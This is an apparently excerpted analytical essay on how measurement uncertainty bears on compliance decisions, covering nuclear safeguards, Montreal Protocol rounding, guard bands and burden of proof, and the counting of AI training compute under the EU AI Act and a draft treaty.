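Critics thought the real dispute was whether to count the 11 tonnes of heavy water that Iran had sent to Oman, which was 110 times the excess in November. Albright and Stricker (2017), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, point out that Iran still owned this stock and had no buyer for it. In February 2017 Iran had 124.2 tonnes at home, or 135.2 tonnes including the stock in Oman. Murphey (2016), in *U.N. Nuclear Watchdog Confirms Iran Shipped Sensitive Material Abroad*, reports that the US and its allies also wanted a real sale but accepted the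 shipment as a step in the right direction.

The parties dealt with a stricter limit in a similar way. Iran could keep enriched uranium gas containing up to 202.8 kilograms of uranium, or the equivalent in other forms. The IAEA counted 101.7 kilograms in February 2017. Iran estimated that another 99.9 kilograms was stuck in processing equipment, which the IAEA found consistent with its own assessment. Albright and Stricker very roughly estimated that waste held another 50 to 100 kilograms, which would bring the total to about 250 to 300 kilograms. The Joint Commission had exempted the uranium in the equipment and the waste, partly because it was hard to recover. These exemptions let the commission leave the cap at 202.8 kilograms without having to excuse a breach.

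The reaction to a small excess also depends on why it happened. In November 2019 the IAEA (2019) verified a stock of 131.5 tonnes, only slightly more than in February 2016. But the United States had left the deal the year before, and Iran was abandoning its commitments in stages. Iran's openness about its breach had counted in its favor in 2016, when it also corrected the breach, but in 2019 it announced the excess to put pressure on the other parties.

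### Rounding under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, applies a tolerance without discretion. Countries report how much they produce and consume, and the treaty's secretariat rounds the figures before comparing them with the limits. If a limit is 1.0 and a country reports 1.04, rounding to one decimal place makes the country compliant.

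The figures are in tonnes weighted by how much damage each chemical does. For the most harmful common refrigerants, which have a weight of 1, an amount below 50 kilograms rounds to zero. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced many of them, do much less damage. A common one, HCFC-22, has a weight of 0.055, so a country could use about 900 kilograms of it and still have a rounded total of zero.

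The parties addressed this problem in *Decision XXIII/30* (InforMEA, 2011). According to the text from UNEP, the UN's environment program, many developing countries used only small quantities of HCFCs, and rounding to one decimal place could let a substantial amount of use continue. The decision therefore required the secretariat to use two decimal places for HCFC data from 2011 onward, so that only amounts of HCFC-22 below about 90 kilograms round to zero. The parties did not apply the change to earlier data, so it made no country noncompliant for a past year.

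Rounding gives every country the same absolute margin, which is a much larger share of a small limit. With one decimal place, a country with a limit of 0.2 could report up to 0.249, nearly 25 percent over, while a country with a limit of 100 had a margin of 0.05 percent. This tolerance was not set to match the error in the data, which could be far larger for a national total. Its advantage is that governments don't have to decide whether to forgive an ally or accuse a rival.

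### Material unaccounted for

The IAEA also checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. It compares how much material should be in a plant with how much is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

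Suppose a plant that processes plutonium starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships out 7,950, and ends with 500. The records imply a closing stock of 550, so the plant has 50 kilograms of "material unaccounted for" (MUF). In a plant that handles only sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count, MUF should be zero. In one that dissolves and mixes material, some difference is normal because every measurement contains an error. If the standard uncertainty of the whole balance is 1 percent of the additions, or 80 kilograms, a plant that had lost no plutonium would still appear to be missing 50 kilograms or more about one year in four. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb.

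Inspectors have to choose how large a difference triggers an alarm. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes four goals for which the agency's advisers proposed values in 1977: the quantity to detect, the time allowed, the probability of detection, and the probability of a false alarm. Stating both probabilities makes the trade-off between them explicit. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, the alarm threshold is 132 kilograms. A country would have to take 263 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 percent.

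A country willing to divert less each year, such as 40 kilograms, would trigger the alarm in only about one year in eight. An alarm is a reason to recheck the records and measure again, not a finding of violation, so a false alarm does much less harm than a false accusation would.

Access again makes the margin smaller. Nuclear Engineering International gives a relative uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent for the instruments that inspectors use on nuclear material without taking samples, and 0.1 to 1 percent for laboratory analysis, which requires the country to let inspectors take samples. If better measurements reduced the uncertainty of the plant's balance to 0.1 percent, the alarm threshold would fall to 13 kilograms, and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting 26 missing kilograms.

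That is still more than three significant quantities. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms with the same two error rates would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 percent. More frequent balances would help, because less material passes through in each period, but a slow diversion would then be spread over more periods. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which do not depend on measuring the whole flow.

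*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an earlier argument by an analyst named Miller that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants. The agency had accepted the 1977 values for these goals only as provisional guidelines, so it broke no rule by missing them. Miller still thought the agency should treat them as the standard for effective safeguards, partly to keep the system credible and partly to push countries to guard their own material more strictly.

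## Who should bear the risk of measurement error

When the United States charged the Soviet Union with "likely" violations, doubt about the measurements counted against the accused, whereas on British roads it counts against the police. Either choice can be right, depending partly on how much harm a false accusation would do compared with a missed violation.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a regulator has measured a firm and puts the probability of a breach at p. Let C1 be the cost of a false violation and C2 the cost of a missed one. If the regulator finds a violation, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)C1. If it finds none, the expected cost is pC2. Finding a violation is the cheaper choice when pC2 > (1 − p)C1, which rearranges to

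p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The table applies this rule to the earlier laboratory example, with a limit of 100, a standard uncertainty of 5 and almost no prior knowledge.

| Cost of a missed violation (C2) | Find a violation if p exceeds | Reading needed | Resulting decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of C1 | 10/11, or 91% | 106.7 | Guarded rejection |
| Equal to C1 | 1/2, or 50% | 100 | Simple acceptance |
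| Ten times C1 | 1/11, or 9% | 93.3 | Guarded acceptance |

The calculation also works backward, so every guard band implies a judgment about how much worse a false violation is than a missed one. Guarded rejection at the 5 percent level implies that a false violation is 19 times as bad. The police who wanted 99.9 percent confidence before issuing a speeding ticket were implicitly treating it as 999 times as bad.

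Legal scholars use the same rule to analyze standards of proof. MIT OpenCourseWare teaches it as "Kaplan's formula", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives a threshold of 0.9 for a criminal court that considers a false conviction nine times as bad as a false acquittal. Critics object that the formula ignores the benefits of correct decisions. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther 2026) sets out a more general version that includes them. There, C1 is the total difference in value between clearing a compliant firm and wrongly penalizing it, and C2 is the total difference in value between catching a violator and letting it go.

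High stakes alone do not justify a strict threshold. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying both costs by the same factor does not change the balance between them. If C1 rises from €10 million to €1 billion and C2 from €1 million to €100 million, the threshold is still 10/11. Günther instead assumes that only the cost of a false conviction grows with the punishment, which implies that murder requires stronger proof than shoplifting. But Günther deliberately leaves out the social benefit of deterring or locking up dangerous people, which a regulator could hardly ignore.

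The rule also doesn't fix the ratio of wrongful findings to missed breaches. Suppose the threshold is 91 percent and 100 firms each have a 95 percent chance of being in breach. The regulator finds against all of them, about five wrongly, and misses no breaches. If each firm has an 85 percent chance instead, the regulator finds against none and misses about 85 breaches.

The last row of the table raises a harder problem, because the rule calls for a finding of violation at a reading of 94, where the chance of a breach is only 12 percent. Günther rejects any threshold below one-half, because a judge should never convict someone who is more likely innocent than guilty. This is a strong objection to punishing the firm, but a much weaker one if the regulator is only deciding whether to let the firm go ahead. A doctor may reasonably give a mild treatment to a patient with a 12 percent chance of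 a fatal disease.

Kaplow draws a similar distinction. The cost-ratio approach fits decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a power plant, approving a drug or allowing a merger. It works poorly for penalties for past conduct because it takes that conduct as given, while the main purpose of a penalty is to influence how people act in the first place.

### How error leads firms to comply too much or too little

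Firms choose how close to a limit they operate, and they know that measurements can be wrong. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a profit-maximizing firm that doesn't know exactly where a court will draw the line. The model also applies when the limit is known but the measurement is inexact, because the marginal effect on the firm's chance of being held liable is the same.

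Measurement error has two opposing effects on a firm's incentives. It weakens the reason to comply, because a violator may escape a penalty. But it also gives the firm a reason to do more than the law requires, because each step further inside the limit reduces its chance of having to pay anything.

Suppose the limit is 100, u is 5, and the regulator compares readings directly with the limit. A firm operating at 100 causes €20 million of harm, and each unit above or below that adds or removes €1 million of harm. The last unit is also worth €1 million to the firm, so 100 is the best level for society. A firm found in violation must pay for all the harm it causes.

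At 100, the firm has a 50 percent chance of paying €20 million, so its expected payment is €10 million. At 99, it has a 42 percent chance of paying €19 million, an expected payment of about €8 million. Giving up one unit costs the firm €1 million and saves it about €2 million, so it stays below the limit even though society would be better off if it didn't.

If u were 40, the same step would reduce the chance of liability only from 50 to 49 percent. That would save the firm about €0.7 million, less than the unit is worth, so the firm would have reason to exceed the limit. In both cases the incentives are asymmetrical even though high readings are as likely as low ones.

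Guard bands change these incentives as well as the verdicts. With u at 5 and guarded rejection at 108.2, moving from 100 to 101 raises the firm's expected payment by only about €0.6 million and earns it about €1 million. The firm therefore exceeds the limit, much as some German drivers used the deduction from camera readings to drive faster. With guarded acceptance at 91.8, the firm would save €1.4 million by moving from 100 to 99, so it would stay below the limit.

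### Deterring harm without discouraging lawful activity

Kaplow calls the loss of lawful activity "chilling" and weighs it against deterrence. In the basic model, some people have opportunities to do harmful things and others to do harmless ones, and the authorities can't always tell them apart. Accepting weaker evidence raises the expected penalty for both groups.

Suppose a regulator considers lowering its line from 108 to 104. This would prevent 20 breaches a year, each doing €5 million more harm than it earns the violator. It would also discourage 30 lawful projects worth €2 million each. The regulator should lower the line, because the gain of €100 million exceeds the loss of €60 million. If the lawful projects were worth €4 million each, the loss would be €120 million and the line should stay at 108.

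This calculation doesn't include the probability that any particular firm broke the limit. Kaplow therefore concludes that familiar standards such as "more likely than not" have almost no connection with the best threshold. The authorities should accept weak evidence when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk, but demand very strong evidence when the harm is small and hard to deter and many useful projects might be abandoned.

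A stricter standard of proof can even increase the number of false findings. Suppose 100 breaches a year each lead to an investigation, and each investigation has a 2 percent chance of ending in a finding against an innocent firm. That makes two false findings a year. If the regulator demands stronger evidence, the chance falls to 1.5 percent, but weaker deterrence might raise breaches to 200 a year, which would lead to three false findings.

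False findings of violation can also weaken deterrence by making compliance less worthwhile. If violators have a 60 percent chance of a €10 million fine and compliant firms have a 10 percent chance, complying saves a firm €5 million on average. If the risk to compliant firms rises to 20 percent, complying saves only €4 million. Reducing the violators' risk from 60 to 50 percent instead would have the same effect in this calculation. But in an experiment by Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more than acquitting the guilty did.

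Kaplow acknowledges that the data for such calculations are rarely available. Regulators and courts can't look up how many lawful projects a lower line would discourage, so much of the debate is about who should bear the burden.

### The argument that the accuser must prove a breach

One side argues as follows:

1. A finding of violation brings penalties and a loss of reputation, which a party that complied does not deserve.
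2. The accuser chooses whom to pursue and may have motives other than enforcing the limit.
3. Anyone who uses such power should first show that the accusation is true.
4. A reading close to the limit does not show this.
5. Doubt about the measurement should therefore favor the regulated party, which means guarded rejection.

The second premise is strongest when the accuser is a government. A demanding standard of proof makes it harder for officials to pursue a regime's political opponents. Kaplow notes that this reason for a demanding standard can apply to civil cases as well as criminal ones. It also applies to treaties, where the accuser may be a rival state and there may be no judge.

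The fourth premise depends on how much proof the accuser needs. In an American civil case, the party that sues must usually show only that its claim is more likely true than not. A reading of 101 in the laboratory example meets that standard, because a breach is then 58 percent likely. The accuser can therefore satisfy the burden of proof without a guard band. That burden justifies guarded rejection only if wrongly finding a violation is also worse than missing one.

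Another objection is that proof may be impossible when the measurement is poor. If u is 40, guarded rejection at the 5 percent level requires a reading of about 166, so a firm whose true value is 140 would escape about three times in four. Defenders of the argument can reply that the enforcer should get a better instrument instead of relying on weaker evidence. That reply is good if a better instrument exists and the enforcer can use it, but the accused may control the site or records that a better measurement would need.

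### The argument that whoever creates the risk should carry the doubt

The opposing argument starts from the regulated party's choices:

1. The regulated party decides how close to the limit to operate, and it gains from operating there.
2. Other people suffer much of the harm if it goes over.
3. It keeps the records and controls access, so it can reduce the doubt more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Whoever creates a doubt for gain, and can most cheaply remove it, should bear the cost if it remains.
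5. Doubt about the measurement should therefore count against the regulated party, which means guarded acceptance.

However, operating at 99 is lawful, and this rule penalizes firms that do so. As calculated earlier, a firm must keep its true value at or below about 83.6 to have a 95 percent chance of passing guarded acceptance. If lawmakers had wanted firms to stay that low, they could have enacted a lower limit. The best answer to this objection is that a firm can operate closer to the limit by measuring better. Halving u would raise 83.6 to about 91.8.

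That answer relies on the third premise, which is sometimes false. The error may come from the inspector's equipment, or from a gap in scientific knowledge that the firm can't fill. A party can also have excellent evidence and still fail to convince anyone, like the Soviet officials who knew the yields of their own tests.

The second premise is true of large breaches, but it can overstate the harm from small ones. If harm rises gradually, a firm at 101 does barely more harm than a firm at 99, so missing a slight breach does little harm, even if a breach ten times as large would be a disaster. The argument is much stronger where a slight excess could cause sudden or irreversible harm, or where nobody knows at what level such harm begins.

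The two arguments conflict less if the regulator separates permission from punishment. It could approve only plans with an estimate below 91.8 and impose fines only for readings above 108.2. A firm whose plan came to 95 would have to change it or provide better evidence, but the regulator would not accuse it of a violation. The threshold for fines is an example of guarded rejection, which, according to JCGM 106, authorities often use when they want clear evidence before taking negative action. Permission and punishment are harder to separate when a regulator revokes a license, because revocation both punishes past conduct and restricts future conduct.

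### Limits that already contain a safety margin

Lawmakers may have allowed for measurement error when they chose the limit. Suppose harm begins at 110, u is 5, and they set the limit at 100 so that an inspector can compare readings directly with it. A firm truly at 110 then passes only about 2 percent of the time.

If the inspector adds guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit falls to 91.8. A firm that wants a 95 percent chance of passing must then stay at or below 83.6, which is 24 percent below the level where harm begins. This counts the same uncertainty against the firm twice.

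Adding guarded rejection has the opposite effect. The line rises to 108.2, and the firm at 110 now passes 36 percent of the time. The lawmakers and the inspector may both have thought they were being careful, but the inspector's margin has used up most of the lawmakers' margin.

A second margin can be justified if the gap between 100 and 110 reflects doubt about where harm begins, for example because scientists tested a chemical on animals and had to guess its effect on people. An allowance for error in the inspector's instrument would then cover a separate uncertainty. OIML recommends documenting whether a limit already allows for measurement uncertainty, to avoid what it calls "double accounting".

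### Parties that can influence the size of the error

Firms sometimes have their own reasons to reduce uncertainty. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), greater legal or factual uncertainty harms firms when larger deviations from the law are more likely to bring enforcement. But if the guard band widens with the error, greater uncertainty can help a firm instead. Under guarded rejection at the 5 percent level, for example, poor records that raise u from 5 to 10 cut the chance of a finding against a firm truly at 105 from 26 to 13 percent.

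One remedy is to have the regulator bear the error from its inspector's instruments and the firm bear the error from its own records, which it can reduce. Suppose the firm's records contribute a standard uncertainty of 4 and the inspector's instruments contribute 3. If the errors are independent, the total is the square root of 4² + 3², which is 5. The regulator could base the guard band only on the inspector's share, which puts the line at 104.9. A firm truly at 100 would then have a 16 percent chance of being wrongly found in violation. If it improved its records until they contributed only 1, that chance would fall to 6 percent.

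This remedy requires someone to judge how much of the error was avoidable. It also exposes a firm with poor records to a higher risk of punishment, even if the firm never broke the limit. A separate penalty for bad record-keeping would be fairer in that respect, but it must be large enough that firms don't gain by hiding a breach.

Missing evidence raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to lower the probability of liability when the evidence is incomplete. That makes sense if the evidence was lost by accident or the accuser failed to collect it, but it would reward a firm for deleting its own logs.

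Enforcers can influence the error too. When a laboratory tests an instrument, OIML considers it potentially unfair if most of the uncertainty comes from the laboratory's reference equipment, because the verdict could then depend more on the laboratory than on the instrument. It therefore recommends capping that equipment's uncertainty separately, in addition to the cap on the whole test described earlier. Under guarded acceptance, such a cap also stops an enforcer from making a limit stricter by using worse equipment.

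### Penalties that grow with the excess

The exact position of a limit matters most when crossing it triggers a large fixed penalty. If the limit is 100 and any breach carries a €10 million penalty, a reading of 100.1 costs €10 million more than a reading of 99.9. If the penalty is instead €1 million for each unit above the limit, the difference is only €100,000.

Calfee and Craswell compare a rule under which a violator pays for all the harm it causes with one under which it pays only for the harm above the limit. In the earlier example, the penalty under the first rule jumps from zero to €20 million at the limit, which gives the firm an incentive to stay far below it. The second rule removes that incentive because it has no jump, but it leaves the firm with too little reason to comply. A firm operating at 100 that gives up one unit reduces its expected penalty by only about €0.5 million,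 because half of its readings would have been below the limit anyway.

Raising the penalty to €2 million per unit corrects this, because a firm aiming for 100 would then save about as much in expected penalties by cutting a unit as the unit is worth. A fixed penalty of about €6.3 million plus €1 million per unit has the same effect. Either schedule gives the firm a reason to aim for 100, but the regulator has to know the size of the error to calculate it.

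Graded penalties still cost compliant firms money. At €1 million per unit, a firm truly at the limit of 100 would pay about €2 million on average when u is 5, because it pays for high readings without being compensated for low ones. Calfee and Craswell show that paying firms at the same rate for readings below the limit would make the errors cancel out on average. But every firm would then have to go through the legal process, either to pay or to collect.

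A graded penalty also works much like a price, and a rich firm may decide that a large breach is worth paying for. This is acceptable if the payment covers the harm and lawmakers only want firms to take that harm into account, but it defeats the purpose of the law if they want to prevent such breaches entirely.

Some consequences, such as closing a plant or accusing a state of breaking a treaty, are hard to grade, but the authority can grade the steps that come before them. Suppose a wrongful closure does ten times as much harm as a missed violation, and an unnecessary inspection does one-tenth as much harm as a missed violation. If an inspection would catch any breach, the cost-ratio rule justifies inspecting from a reading of 93.3 but closing the plant only from 106.7.

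## How accurately training compute can be counted

Every decision rule described so far requires a figure for the uncertainty of the measurement. Training compute has no agreed uncertainty figure. No instrument shows the total compute used, so a developer has to calculate it from the machines that did the work or from the design of the model.

Two estimates of a training run's compute can differ because someone measured an input wrongly, made one estimate before the run ended, or counted different operations. A guard band can allow for measurement error, but forecasts and differences in counting rules can shift an estimate by more than measurement error does.

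### Chips, hours and utilization

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × L × U

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and L is the training time in seconds. U is the utilization, the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips never sustain their peak speed because they have to wait for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical utilization of 20 to 60 percent for language-model training.

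One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization, so the total is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, so most of the error in its count comes from utilization, U. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but could only estimate U as between 20 and 60 percent would get a total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 operations. Even frequent chip failures can have little effect on U. During the training of Meta's Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilization by only about 1 percent.

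A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Chips can use 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. If a run used 8-bit numbers and the utilization figure is correct for the 8-bit peak, an estimate based on the 16-bit peak will be about half the true amount of compute.

### Parameters and tokens

The second method needs no information about the chips. For most language models, it uses the formula

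C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is six.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which Erben and colleagues also report, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula's result is about 6 percent too low.

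The simple formula mainly leaves out "attention", the step in which the model relates each token to other tokens in the same text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. About 95 percent of Llama's training used texts of around 8,000 tokens, and the other 5 percent used texts of 131,000 tokens. If attention accounts for all the compute the formula misses, it added about 4 percent to the compute for the shorter texts and more than 60 percent for the longer ones. For a model trained entirely on the longer texts, the formula would miss more than a third of the compute.

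The formula can also greatly overestimate compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P should include only those. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, counting all 400 billion makes the estimate ten times too large.

The formula also omits the compute used to create training examples, counting only the compute used to process them. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. The omission now also affects language models, because they learn from their own answers during reinforcement learning.

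### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The two estimates for a model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, a standard deviation that large means at least one model's estimates differed by more than a factor of two. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sevilla and colleagues that found differences of at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

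Nobody knows the true compute totals for these models, so the disagreement between the two methods doesn't directly measure the error in either. But if the methods were equally accurate and their errors independent, an average ratio of 1.4 would imply a standard uncertainty of roughly 30 percent for each. A developer with complete records should be able to count its compute more accurately.

Close agreement between the two methods can also be misleading. Engineers often calculate utilization by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If a developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels out and the result is 6 × P × D again, so the methods agree perfectly even if the developer has misstated the number of parameters. The comparison is a check only if the utilization comes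 from a separate source, such as counters on the chips.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use an average. Their main text recommends the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product, which is about 18 percent above the lower estimate when the two differ by a factor of 1.4. Their annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always slightly lower than the geometric mean when the estimates differ. Which mean is used could decide a close case. If the estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, and the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below it.

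They also stress that both methods only approximate the true total, because the number of operations performed depends on the chips' software and instruction sets. They therefore advise regulators to acknowledge the approximation in their rules, for example by allowing a margin of error. Like Heim and Koessler, they see little danger in modest errors, since compute thresholds usually differ by factors of ten, though that reasoning doesn't help with a run close to a threshold.

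### Estimates made before the run ends

Regulators often want an estimate before training starts, when the developer can still change its plans. Erben and colleagues describe how the uncertainty shrinks as a project advances. Three to twelve months before training, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will have, but little else. One to three months before, it knows roughly how large the model and the training data will be. Small-scale experiments in the last two to six weeks before training settle most of the remaining choices. In the final days or weeks, the developer commits its chips to a fixed plan and can estimate the total compute with high confidence.

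They recommend that developers notify the EU at that last stage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly requires developers to submit an estimate of total training compute, along with the training code and data, before starting any run above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty's technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and developers would have to report any of these they made.

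A compute forecast based on chips and days can be wrong even if the run's actual compute does not change. Suppose a developer plans to use 10,000 H100s for 26 days at 40 percent utilization, or about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If utilization turns out to be 46 percent, the same calculation gives 1.02 × 10^25. But if the developer still trains on the planned number of tokens, the run will finish in less than 23 days and the total will not change. The total rises only if the developer uses the spare time to train on more data.

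A developer can control much of its forecast error by keeping a running count and stopping before it reaches a limit. But if the count itself is wrong, the developer may cross the limit without knowing.

The training that follows the main run may be the hardest part to forecast. DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, and Erben and colleagues admit they probably would not have predicted such a large share a year earlier. If a developer's main run takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later training makes up 20 percent of the total, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

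### One run under three counting rules

Even a complete and accurate log of every operation leaves open which operations count toward a model's training compute. The EU's AI Act counts activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release, including the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. The question also arises for distillation, which many developers use to train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", and for the trial runs that developers usually do to choose settings, called hyperparameters, for the final run.

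The table compares how the European Commission, Erben and colleagues and Scher and colleagues would count this work.

| Type of work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data is public | Counts only if the data depends on the current state of the model in training | No explicit rule in the definitions |
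| Distillation | Training the teacher does not count; the teacher's outputs appear to count as private synthetic data | Training the teacher does not count; producing its detailed labels for the student does | No explicit rule in the definitions |
| Failed branches and experiments | Do not count if they only taught the developers something | Do not count | Large hyperparameter searches count if they update parameters |
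| Number precision | Every operation counts once | Every operation counts once, with a possible exception for very simple formats | The number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |

Suppose a developer does the work in the next table, all with 16-bit numbers. The figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the last column assumes that the draft covers only such processes. The column also assumes that the search and the final training count as one run.

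| Work | Operations | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Producing the teacher's labels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Searching for hyperparameters | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | | **10.5** | **7.5** | **9.0** |

The same work is above 10^25 under the Commission's rule and below it under the other two. If the developer can measure every item to within 10 percent, the total is between 9.5 × 10^24 and 11.6 × 10^24 under the Commission's rule, and between 6.8 × 10^24 and 8.3 × 10^24 under the rule of Erben and colleagues. These ranges don't overlap, so better measurement could not reconcile them. All three totals are far above the draft treaty's cap of 10^24, but a project one-tenth the size would create the same problem there.

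The developer could also lower the Commission's count from 10.5 to 7.5, without changing the model, by publishing the synthetic data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material. This reason is sensible for data from other sources, but weak when the developer generated the data itself and knows how much compute that took.

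Rejected samples can matter even more. Suppose a model writes ten answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. By the usual formula, writing an answer takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes 6. The Commission counts all ten answers, for a total of 26. Erben and colleagues exclude outputs that never feed into a parameter update, so they would apparently count only 8. They argue that counting synthetic data is impractical, partly because one useful example may have required ten attempts or a hundred. They also want to treat a company that makes its own data the same as one that buys it.

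The largest difference concerns models built from other models. If a developer combines ten models, each trained separately with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission would add up the compute for all ten, giving 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP. They reason that combining models mostly reuses existing abilities, but concede that developers might exploit this rule to hide compute.

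They would also let developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if together these make up less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. A developer that tracked 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could then have used almost 1.24 × 10^25.

The rules on precision rarely matter for runs that use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. But Scher and colleagues' draft converts operations in proportion to the number of bits when it rates chips. If it converts training operations the same way, each 32-bit operation would count as two, and the project in the table would total 18 instead of 9.

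Erben and colleagues generally count every operation equally, but they make a confusing exception for models that use extremely simple numbers. They suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with 0.16 for these models, because each operation uses about 38 times less energy. That leaves most of the operations out of the count, even though the chips performed them.

The draft treaty bans any single "post-training" run above 10^23 FLOP, a limit that Scher and colleagues intend for models that already existed when the treaty began. Its definitions don't state whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could do five runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4.5 × 10^23 in total, without breaking that limit.

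### The EU's 30 percent clause

Paragraph 123 of the European Commission's guidelines lets providers estimate training compute by any method, provided the result is, in their best judgment, accurate to within "30% of the reported estimate". The Commission explains that precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

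If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the permitted error is 2.4 × 10^24, so the true total can be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. More generally, any report between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 is consistent with a true total on either side of the threshold.

The clause allows larger overestimates than underestimates because the 30 percent is a share of the reported figure, not of the true total. A provider whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25 could report as little as 8 × 10^24 (23 percent too low) or as much as 1.49 × 10^25 (43 percent too high).

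The threshold remains 10^25, not 1.3 × 10^25. The AI Act applies its presumption to the computation a provider used, not to the figure the provider reported. The guidelines only explain how the Commission interprets the Act and cannot change a number in it. A provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 cannot subtract 30 percent and declare its model below the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith but its final records show 1.04 × 10^25, the model is above the threshold and the provider must notify the Commission.

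In practice, the clause could work as a tolerance for some models. A provider that honestly puts its training compute at 8 × 10^24 will not notify the Commission, which may never learn that the true figure was higher. But the provider escapes only because nobody has better evidence, and the clause does not require the Commission to disregard such evidence if it appears.

The clause is not a guard band either, because it has no decision rule specifying whether the Commission should compare 10^25 with the provider's best estimate, the top of its range or the bottom. It also gives no confidence level for the 30 percent. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 and errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true total exceeds 10^25 is about 1 in 20 when 95 in 100 estimates fall within the 30 percent, and about 1 in 5 when 30 percent is the standard uncertainty.

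The freedom to choose a method also doesn't let a provider simply pick the lower result. Suppose the two methods give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the average disagreement that Erben and colleagues found. A report of 8.5 × 10^24 meets the accuracy requirement only if the true total is no more than 1.1 × 10^25. It fails if the higher estimate is right, so the provider needs a reason to believe the lower one. A report of 10^25, close to the geometric mean, would meet the requirement whichever estimate is right.

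The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines, and has promised to review them as training methods and the market develop. In May 2026 its page still offered the text of 18 July 2025. Legislators amended the Act itself in 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), but the July 2026 text of Article 51 kept the threshold at 10^25.

### What outsiders could measure

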